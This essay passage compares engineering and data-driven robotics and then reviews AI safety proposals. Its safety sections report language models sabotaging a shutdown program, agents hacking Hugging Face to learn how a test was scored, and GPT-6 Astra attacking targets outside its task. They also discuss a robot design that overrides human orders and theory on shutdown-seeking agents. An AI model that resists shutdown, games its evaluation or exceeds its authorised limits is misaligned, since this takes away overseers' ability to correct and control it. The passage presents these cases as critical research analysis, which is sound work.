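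No active-inference agent has set a record score on ARC-AGI-3, even though the games require exploration, which active inference treats as basic, and rely on the same sort of knowledge about objects that is built into AXIOM. AXIOM's robustness tests changed only colours and shapes, and it learned from immediate rewards. In ARC-AGI-3, it would also have to discover the goal.

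## Whether robots gain more from engineering or from data

A robot can't experiment as freely as a player of ARC-AGI-3's turn-based games, because it can't pause while a glass is falling and a wrong guess may break something. Engineers have traditionally dealt with this by writing down how the robot and its surroundings move and having a program calculate what to do. Many companies that want to build general-purpose robots take a different approach and train a large neural network on recordings of people or robots doing the work.

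### Two ways to control an arm

A common engineering method is model predictive control. The designer supplies equations that predict the next state from the current state x and the command u, written x(next) = f(x, u), and a cost that is higher for worse outcomes. The controller then repeats four steps, often many times a second:

1. **Estimate.** It uses sensor readings to work out the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and of nearby objects.
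2. **Predict.** It uses the equations to calculate where a sequence of commands would lead over the next second or so.
3. **Optimise.** It adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost, such as distance from the target plus effort, while respecting the motors' limits and avoiding obstacles.
4. **Act.** It sends the first command, measures the result and starts again.

Suppose a robot arm has to move a 1-kilogram box 50 centimetres in one second, starting and finishing at rest. If we ignore friction and the arm's own weight, the arm can push the box with 2 newtons for half a second, then brake with the same force. If the box weighs 1.25 kilograms instead, this plan moves it only 40 centimetres. But after a tenth of a second, the controller measures that the box has moved 8 millimetres instead of 10, and it replans with more force.

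Replanning can therefore compensate for small errors in the equations. It helps much less with a crumpled towel, which can bend in too many ways to describe simply and whose folds are mostly out of the camera's view. V-JEPA 2-AC plans in a similar loop, but with a learned model instead of the equations.

A vision-language-action model has neither equations of motion nor an explicit cost to minimise at each step. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that Physical Intelligence built for two-armed robots on wheels. It works like this:

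1. The network receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put away the dishes".
2. It writes a short description of what to do next, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 50 successive sets of target positions and speeds.
4. Simple controllers move the motors towards these targets, at a rate of 50 sets per second.

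If o is what the robot senses, ℓ the instruction, s the subtask and a the movements, the model's probabilities are

p(a, s | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, s) × p(s | o, ℓ)

The instruction affects the movements only through the subtask. The model can therefore learn what to do next from labelled images and people's spoken directions, and how to do it from recordings of many robots.

| | Model predictive control | Vision-language-action model |
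|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Equations, physical measurements and a cost | A network trained on images and text, plus recordings of movements with instructions |
| What a new task needs | A new cost, and sometimes new equations | A new instruction, and often more demonstrations |
| How it handles obstacles | The designer writes them in as limits | It learns from examples, unless engineers add a safety filter |
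| A common cause of failure | Wrong equations or wrong estimates of position | A situation unlike the recordings |

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates how far robots are behind language models in training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset he knew of, with video matched to motor commands, contained about one year of recordings. Many people and robots working together had collected it in less than a year. At roughly that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take 100,000 years.

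Fifteen trillion tokens is about 11 trillion English words, which would take about 89,000 years to read nonstop at 240 words a minute. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 8,300 years, so the size of the gap depends on which language model one chooses.

The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of movement. An hour of reading supplies about 14,400 words, while a robot running π0.5 receives commands containing more than 3 million numbers in an hour. Most of those numbers differ little from the previous ones, so they don't carry 200 times as much information as the words. But there is no agreed way to convert an amount of text into an equivalent amount of movement data, and nobody has established that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot.

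Goldberg considers two substitutes for real robot data: simulation and online video. Simulation works well for flying and walking. For example, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, then used it on real robots without further training. Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects, where friction and tiny changes of shape matter. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is extremely difficult.

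Goldberg proposes using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering to get robots working, then letting them collect data on the job. Engineers would start with tasks in which the objects vary but the surroundings do not. They would combine learned components with established methods for planning movements and filtering sensor readings, so they could test and repair each part separately. As the robots improved, they would move on to related tasks.

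Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has done this with parcels. In four years its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data, which works out to about 520 packages per machine per hour. Each machine drops a package a few times an hour, or well under 1% of the time, and people help when it does. The company has since used the data to teach robots to stack packages, a very different skill from sorting them. Goldberg says he has been told that Waymo's cars also combine engineering and learning in this way.

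He has a commercial interest in this approach, but he accepts Sutton's argument that learned systems will eventually overtake engineering. He worries that investors and the public may not wait that long, and he thinks robots have to be useful before they can collect much data.

### Collecting data faster

Companies that favour more data reply that collection has already sped up. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week and declared that data no longer limited robotics. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data, or about 11 if the rate doubled every year. Goldberg's estimate is a poor forecast if collection keeps accelerating, though nobody knows whether it can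 double for that long.

Generalist's recordings also differ from the kind Goldberg was counting, because they came from people wearing low-cost devices as they worked. When Generalist announced the next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, it said that the basic training of both models used no robot data. Levine argues that substitutes for robot data limit what a robot can learn, so the performance of these models is a useful test of his view.

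Generalist found that GEN-0's error after training for a particular task depended on the amount of earlier training data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement in recordings that the model has not seen, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and the company estimated D_c and α from its results. Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, this one has no term for the error that would remain even with unlimited data. People do the same task in different ways, so some error must remain and the curve must eventually flatten. A low average error also doesn't guarantee success, because a robot can drop a cup after one bad movement.

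Model size mattered as well as data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion kept improving. In blind comparisons on real robots, Generalist also found that more pre-training raised success rates. But the best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also required more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Its training set had grown to more than half a million hours. The company reported success rates on three tasks:

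| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's averages for the weaker models, 19% and 64%, match the averages of these three tasks, so they are little evidence of how GEN-1 performs on other tasks. The company acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also benefited from reinforcement learning, human guidance and other improvements, so its gain over GEN-0 does not show the effect of extra data alone. The comparison with the model that had no pre-training is clearer, although that model used GEN-0's design. It suggests that recordings of people can help robots a great deal if the robots also get some experience of their own.

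Even a 99% success rate may not be enough for a factory. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so if it did nothing else, it would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail on about three.

*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced Generalist's next model in August 2026. The model can attempt a task after seeing it once. It keeps a recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its 30-second memory, without changing its weights. On ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small updates to its weights, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised this to 83%. The demonstration could also come from a simulator, though the model had never trained on simulated data. The gap between simulation and reality therefore seems a smaller obstacle than Goldberg suggests, at least for showing a trained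 model what to do.

All these results come from Generalist's own trials on tasks it chose. NVIDIA likewise tested its own model, GR00T N1.5, on 12 tasks for which it had collected no remote-control recordings. The model succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor. The tasks were not entirely new to the model, because NVIDIA had trained it on artificially generated examples of them.

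### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested whether varied training data helps a robot cope with a new place. Its model π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest included recordings of other robots, web images with captions or questions, and descriptions of subtasks.

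Black and colleagues then used the model in three homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer, usually taking two to five minutes. They found that it succeeded consistently over ten trials of each task, but their main scores count completed steps rather than finished tasks. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink would score about 50%, which may overstate how useful the result is to its owner.

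A separate experiment in mock homes varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance generally improved with more places, and with all 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This result depended on the other training data, because models trained only on data from mobile robots did much worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

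Recordings of other robots improved performance generally, while web data mattered most for recognising unfamiliar kinds of object. Using GPT-4 to choose the subtasks produced the worst results of the methods tested, so broad knowledge of language was not enough to direct this robot well. The robot also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, missed spills hidden by its own arm, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

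These were the company's own tests too. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania independently ran more than 300 trials of a version of the company's earlier model, π0. The robot often behaved sensibly in unfamiliar scenes, but it sometimes froze partway through a task.

### A controlled comparison

The most carefully controlled evidence is a study by the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). TRI calls a robot foundation model that learns from demonstrations of many tasks a "large behaviour model". The researchers trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of data, including recordings of more than 500 tasks. They then trained it further on individual tasks and compared it with networks of the same design that had learned only one task each.

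The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 for each task, model and set of conditions. The evaluators tested the models in random order without knowing which was which. Before each trial, they matched the scene to a reference image so that every model started with the same arrangement of objects. TRI was testing its own models, but these precautions made it harder for the evaluators to favour one.

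Pre-training helped most in unfamiliar conditions. On 16 simulated tasks included in pre-training, the pre-trained model did significantly better than the single-task networks on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 after the researchers changed the conditions. It was significantly worse on one task under each set of conditions. When asked to turn a cup upside down, for instance, it succeeded only about a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never moved from its starting position.

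The pre-trained model also learned new tasks from fewer demonstrations. In simulation, it needed less than 30% of the data to match the single-task networks. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, the pre-trained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task network did with all of them. The single-task network never completed that task. Other tasks, such as slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, remained hard for both.

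The saving does not account for the 1,700 hours of pre-training. If a new task would otherwise need ten hours of demonstrations, pre-training saves about seven, so it would take about 240 new tasks to recover the time. That is reasonable for a company with many customers, but not for a factory that needs one robot for one job. Without further training on a specific task, the large model did no better overall than the single-task networks and did worse in some of the real-world tests. The researchers later found an error in how they had prepared its training data, which may have contributed to these results.

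TRI compared two sets of networks that both learned by imitation, so its results support scaling over a different way of using data but do not show whether scaling works better than model-based engineering.

### Tidying a simulated house by inference

Researchers at VERSES, the company behind AXIOM, compared a largely hand-designed robot with one that had learned its skills. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal et al., 2025) used the Habitat simulator, in which a wheeled robot with one arm moves objects around furnished rooms.

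The robot used a hierarchy of models. The top model chose a skill, such as picking up an object. Another chose the direction from which to approach the object, and tried a different direction if the attempt failed. The lowest was a controller that used equations for the arm and wheels to reduce the difference between the robot's predicted position and its goal. If the arm could not reach the object, the remaining error caused the controller to move the wheels as well.

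The baseline system, from *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (Gu, Chaplot and colleagues, 2022), learned each skill by reinforcement learning. A task counted as a success only if the robot completed every stage.

| Task | Active inference | Learned skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy five objects | 72.5% | 71% |
| Move groceries in and out of an open fridge | 77% | 64% |
| Set a table from a closed drawer and fridge | 50% | 29% |
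| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The learned system trained for 100 million steps on each of seven skills. Pezzato and colleagues instead adjusted their robot's skills by hand over a few practice runs, then tested the robot in unfamiliar layouts. The result shows that good equations and hand-written skills can replace a lot of training in a suitable setting.

However, people had supplied much of what the robot needed to know. Each skill was a fixed sequence of goals, with separate routines for opening drawers and fridges. The robot received a floor plan, the starting position and destination of each object, and the state of the doors and drawers. It navigated with a conventional route-planning algorithm instead of active inference. The simulator also made grasping easy, because any object within 15 centimetres of the gripper could snap to it.

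The robot's ability to retry may explain part of its lead, because the baseline carried out its skills in a fixed order and didn't change the plan after a failure. An ordinary program with the same equations, information and retries might have done equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for engineering than for active inference.

### Learning on the job

Robots trained by imitation may not learn to recover from their mistakes even with more demonstrations. Skilled people rarely make the same mistakes as the robot, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from them. If a robot has a 1% chance each second of making a mistake it cannot recover from, its chance of getting through a two-minute task is 0.99^120, or about 30%. Halving the risk raises this to 55%.

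Jianlan Luo, chief scientist of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, is among those who think robots must keep learning from their own experience. He and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a method for this in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A robot practised a task while a person watched and occasionally corrected it. After one to two and a half hours of training, the robot succeeded almost every time at precise jobs such as assembling parts of a computer.

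Physical Intelligence applied the same idea to a large model in π∗0.6 (2025). The model first learns from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and from corrections by people who take over when it goes wrong. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. If an action improves this estimate more than expected, the training program labels it good. The model learns from both good and bad actions, and is then prompted to produce good ones. The company reported that this more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

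This is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend, but the robot already had to be competent enough to succeed sometimes, and people still had to supervise it. Practice on real robots also takes time and wears out equipment. Goldberg's plan also requires a robot with some initial competence, which he would achieve through engineering, while Physical Intelligence uses pre-training. Both then rely on working robots to supply better data.

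### Robots at work in late 2026

Most robots at work in late 2026 were industrial machines that repeated a narrow range of movements. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Robots that handled more variety, such as Ambi's sorting machines and Waymo's taxis, usually did one kind of job and had people available to help.

By late 2025, humanoid robots had begun commercial work, but on a small scale. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, where they loaded metal parts for welding. That is less than a full-time employee works in a year, and the task hardly changed from day to day.

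General-purpose models were starting to reach customers by April 2026, when Generalist gave selected partners access to GEN-1. Its published success rates came from Generalist's own trials, but they suggest that a scaled model can become reliable at selected tasks after about an hour of robot data. GEN-1.5's lower scores show that doing a new task almost immediately is much harder, and π0.5 still makes mistakes in ordinary kitchens. These results do not establish that a robot could run a household unsupervised.

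Some robots already combine engineering with learning from data. In π0.5, a large network chooses the movements, and conventional controllers turn its targets into motor commands by correcting the difference between each joint's actual and target positions. The system has no separate route planning or collision detection, so the network has to learn to avoid obstacles. Ambi relies more on engineering. Its systems explicitly calculate how to move an arm, and they also use networks trained on millions of packages. Ambi's machines work in a setting that their designers understand well, whereas a household robot has to deal with objects on the floor that its designers can't predict.

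## Whether these systems would be safer

Supporters of first-principles and embodied AI often argue that their systems would be safer as well as more capable. Safety includes avoiding accidents, such as a robot arm hitting someone, and alignment, meaning that a system pursues what people actually want.

### Models that people can inspect

Friston and colleagues call most leading AI systems "black boxes". An active-inference agent would instead have explicit beliefs and preferences, so people could query its model and examine how it reached a conclusion. The researchers expect this to make bias easier to find and measure. AXIOM's readable structure, for example, let its designers set it to ignore colour.

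This advantage may shrink as models grow. An agent that chooses the structure of its own model will create unnamed variables, and researchers will have to work out what each one represents. Those who study language models already face that task and have made some progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps a model took to produce particular answers, although their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

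Friston and colleagues also accept that a readable model can still be biased, because an agent that learns from discriminatory records will form discriminatory beliefs. They expect society to need new policies, regulation and ethical norms to deal with this.

### Asimov's First Law as a formula

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) sketches how an active-inference agent might look after people. In active inference, an agent's preferences are part of its model, so a robot that could infer a person's model would learn what that person wants.

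One proposal defines a person's harm at a given moment as −ln p(d), where p(d) is the probability that the person's own model assigns to their current experience. If that model gives a warm room a probability of 0.9 and a cold one 0.1, the warm room counts as 0.105 nats of harm and the cold one as 2.303.

As an illustration, they translate the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their robot would choose the action a with the lowest value of

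G(a) = D[p(h|a) ‖ p\*(h)] + E[−ln p(o|h)]

Here h is the person's harm, p(h|a) is the robot's prediction of that harm after the action, and o is what the robot would observe. The designer chooses p\*(h), which gives low harm a high probability. The first term is the risk and the second is the ambiguity, so a robot that was unsure how someone felt would have a reason to ask. Asimov's other two laws require a robot to obey orders and protect itself. Da Costa and colleagues think a robot could learn both from the First Law, because disobeying people harms them and a broken robot cannot protect anyone.

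A designer can state a preference clearly and still get it wrong. They might divide harm into minor and serious, with preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as for success and failure in the robot-arm example. If the robot can observe harm perfectly, ambiguity is zero and only risk matters.

| Chance that the action causes serious harm | Risk if the preferred probability of serious harm is 0.1 | Risk if it is one in a million |
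|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.056 |

With the first preference, the robot would choose the dangerous action, because a 10% chance of serious harm matches the preferred distribution exactly. The second preference fixes this. Anyone could read the original numbers, but only someone who knew how the formula would use them could spot the danger.

The definition of harm has a similar weakness. Someone with a chronic illness may expect pain nine days out of ten. A robot that treated this expectation as a preference would count a pain-free day as more harmful than a painful one. Da Costa and colleagues intend the model to describe how things should be from the person's point of view, so they could reply that this robot had inferred the wrong model. But a robot that learns by watching people still has to distinguish what they want from what they have learned to tolerate.

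Da Costa and colleagues raise several problems with their own proposal. Understanding other minds also helps an agent to manipulate them, and even a benevolent robot might tell people white lies. The robot would do what it thought best for people even if people ordered otherwise. Da Costa and colleagues therefore recommend limiting its power to intervene until it understands better than humans do what benefits people. If it served several people, someone would have to decide how to weigh one person's harm against another's, which they call an ethical and societal question. They also say that researchers are a long way from putting these laws into practice beyond toy examples.

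### Goals and the off switch

Paolo and colleagues expect goals to be easier to adjust than data, and they compare aligning an embodied agent to bringing up a child or training a pet. They acknowledge that such agents would still need oversight, and their example of recommendation systems shows why. A recommendation system has a clear goal, keeping people engaged, which its owner can easily change. But Paolo and colleagues note that pursuing this goal can encourage addictive behaviour, so the difficult part is choosing a goal whose consequences people will like.

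Paolo and colleagues also want agents to prioritise their own survival and their ties to people, and Friston and colleagues connect an agent's preferences to its continued existence. Either design could give an agent a reason to resist being switched off.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced agent would tend to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win while it is off. Adding survival as a separate goal would strengthen this tendency by giving the robot a reason to stay on after the game ended.

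Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have random rewards drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in three cases out of four. If avoiding shutdown gives it a choice of 99 outcomes instead of three, this rises to 99 cases out of 100.

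The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in environments with certain symmetries. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and trained networks do not choose perfectly, so the theorem does not show how often a real system will resist shutdown. But it suggests that developers cannot assume an agent with an ordinary goal will accept shutdown.

One possible solution is to make AI systems uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, a robot whose goal is to benefit its owner might have a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 6 if the owner always judges correctly, because the owner will stop the plan whenever it is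 bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

That reason weakens if the robot doubts the owner's judgement. If the owner is right with probability r, letting the owner decide is worth 10r − 4 points, which is better than acting immediately only if r is above 0.6. Active-inference agents track uncertainty, so they could in principle reason this way. But a robot like the one Da Costa and colleagues describe, which can override orders for people's own good, might stop deferring once it became confident that it knew better.

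### Language models can resist shutdown too

A system can interfere with an off switch without having a body or a built-in survival goal. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, had language models solve simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received notice that the computer would shut down if they continued. They could edit the program that carried out the shutdown.

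Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged that program to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere. The rate reached 97% in some versions of the test. Small changes in the prompt's wording changed the rate greatly, and the models resisted more when it suggested that their own survival was at stake.

The models may have been trying to finish the task rather than to survive. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and told the models explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, the models they examined stopped resisting. Palisade also clarified its instructions, but Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 still sometimes resisted. Either explanation supports Omohundro's argument, because he expected resistance even from systems whose only goal was to complete a task. The experiment gives no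 reason to think that adding a desire to survive would help.

### Internal states as a safety system

In a paper published in *Neuron* on 1 April 2026, Kadambi and colleagues argue that internal embodiment, which would give AI something like bodily needs, would also make it safer. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) quotes Kadambi saying that AI systems "have no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas animals have to avoid risks to survive. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, her co-author Marco Iacoboni says that without such disincentives, a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation.

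The paper's evidence concerns perception. In a point-light display, about a dozen dots mark the main joints of a human body, and people easily recognise the figure. When Kadambi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0 a still image of one, it described a constellation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro did much better, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had trouble when the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees.

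That illustration used a single figure. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) reports a proper test with 158 moving displays of one person. The models had to choose the right action from three options and, in a separate test, the right intention. Guessing would score 33.3%, and two people averaged 93.3%.

| Model | Action | Intention |
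|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1% | 31.0% |

Guessing on 158 displays would usually produce a score between 26% and 41%, and nine of the twelve scores fall within that range. The models did no better overall on another 70 displays of two people interacting.

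Part of the gap may come from how the researchers presented the displays. Each model received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that would cover about a quarter of a second, less than one walking step. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information. The two people's score is a fair comparison only if they saw the same eight frames.

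There seems to be no published retest of the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence is *ActionLens* (2026), which tests people and models on questions about human actions in ordinary videos. People answered 91.0% correctly, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5.2 and 44.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. On questions about where someone was looking, people scored 89.6% and the best model scored 47.2%. These models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so whether the newest models would pass is unknown.

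The results do not show that the models fall short because they lack bodies. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 23 points on *ActionLens* although neither has a body, so a model's design and training matter a great deal. Kadambi and colleagues also note that newborns, who have had very little practice at moving about, respond to point-light displays. Their response fits an evolved prior in human vision at least as well as it fits learning from bodily experience.

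None of these tests measured safety. The proposed connection to safety is that models would track variables such as confidence and processing load, which would influence what they did. A model with low confidence might ask a question instead of inventing an answer. This sounds useful, but it may not require anything like a bodily need. A developer could have a model ask for help whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below 80%. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models could already estimate this chance fairly well on some kinds of question.

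Some of the proposed tests could reward unsafe behaviour. In one, a model would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this conflicted with its assigned task. A model that did well would have learned to put these needs before its instructions.

Kadambi and colleagues also want to test whether agents help each other. They cite an experiment in which simulated agents with internal needs did so only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's shortage affected the other. A designer who wanted a caring robot would therefore have to link its needs to people's and give it a reliable way to sense how those people were doing.

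### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun would put the safeguards into the part of the system that chooses actions. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model, such as a JEPA, and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers permanently fix one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, and a network called the critic learns to predict the agent's future intrinsic cost. LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI, and has since proposed adding guardrails that every plan must satisfy.

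LeCun's planner is attractive because it would check each plan against the same limits, however someone worded the request. A language model instead learns from examples to refuse dangerous requests, and an unusual prompt can sometimes get around that training.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that LeCun's paper has an unsolved technical alignment problem. LeCun suggests, for example, that an agent's intrinsic cost could fall when it perceives joy in people nearby, which should encourage empathy. But a fixed program has to calculate joy from something it can detect, such as smiles or tone of voice, so an agent could lower the cost by pressuring people to smile. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a powerful agent care about people, and that agents with the drives LeCun describes could try to escape human control.

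The planner's search adds to the problem. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that one in every hundred dangerous plans is safe. If the planner considers 1,000 dangerous plans, about ten will pass the guardrail. Dangerous plans are often quicker, so the plan that scores best may well be one of those ten. A more thorough search will find more of these misjudged plans unless the world model improves too.

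LeCun compares making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by testing and refining them over many years. This approach is reasonable for faults that people can see and correct, such as a robot that drives too fast, but it works less well for Byrnes's main concern, an agent that has a reason to hide its faults or stop people from correcting them.

### Limits that physics can prove

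For some physical dangers, designers can do better than test and refine. Consider a robot that is approaching a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed towards it, and k a constant that the designer chooses. The rule is

v ≤ k × d

If the robot obeys this rule, its distance after t seconds is at least d₀e^(−kt), where d₀ is the starting distance. This number gets smaller but never reaches zero, so the robot cannot hit the wall. With k set to 1 per second, the limits are:

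| Distance from the wall | Maximum speed | Braking needed to stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s² |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² |

A robot that starts 2 metres from a wall and always moves towards it at the maximum allowed speed will be about 10 centimetres away after three seconds. Engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

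- **The robot can brake hard enough.** If a wet floor limits braking to 0.8 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 2 metres away.
- **It measures distance accurately.** If its sensor reads 10 centimetres too high, the rule still allows 0.1 m/s at the moment of contact. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the largest possible error from every reading.
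- **Its readings are recent.** At the maximum speed, the robot is always one second from the wall. If its camera freezes and the robot keeps moving at the same speed, it will crash one second later.
- **It detects the wall, and the wall stays still.** A sensor may miss a sheet of glass. A person half a metre away who walks towards the robot at 1 m/s will reach it in half a second even if it stops at once.

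Safety rules for industrial robots already account for some of these problems. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) covers robots that work beside people, and normally assumes that a person may approach at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot takes 0.4 seconds to detect someone and stop, the person can cover 64 centimetres in that time, so the gap between them must include that distance as well as the robot's own movement.

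Data-driven systems can have such guarantees too, because engineers can place a speed limiter between the motors and any controller, including a large vision-language-action model. The limiter passes on safe commands and reduces unsafe ones. π0.5 has no collision detection of its own, so it could benefit from a limiter.

The harder problem is that many kinds of harm can't be described by an equation. Equations from physics can be used to limit the speed of a robot's arm, but not to determine whether the robot is handing someone the wrong medicine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed extending the method. The system would need a world model, a precise definition of safety, and a program that could prove the AI meets that definition. The proof would be only as good as the world model and the definition.

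### An AI that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is safer not to build autonomous agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities.

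Like an active-inference agent, a Scientist AI would update explicit beliefs by Bayesian reasoning, but it would have no preferences to act on. The proposal conflicts with the case for embodiment. If an AI has to act to understand the world, as Paolo and colleagues believe, a system that only explains data will learn less. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to suggest useful experiments, which people could carry out.

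A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Suppose it gives one theory a probability of 90% and a rival theory 10%. The first theory predicts a 0.01% chance of serious harm and the second predicts 5%. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is about 0.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block the action. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would allow it.

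The proposal has weaknesses too. A company could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out each answer. Companies that want AI to do work would have a strong incentive to do this. The guardrail could also fail if none of its theories included the real danger. Bengio and colleagues would use large neural networks to approximate the Bayesian calculations, so a Scientist AI might be no easier to inspect than other networks. Their paper sets out a research plan and does not test a finished system.

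### Failures of scaled systems in 2026

An incident in July 2026 supports Bengio's concern about powerful agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The research organisation METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

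GPT-6 Astra also went beyond its instructions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a version without its usual cyber safeguards attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* described a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

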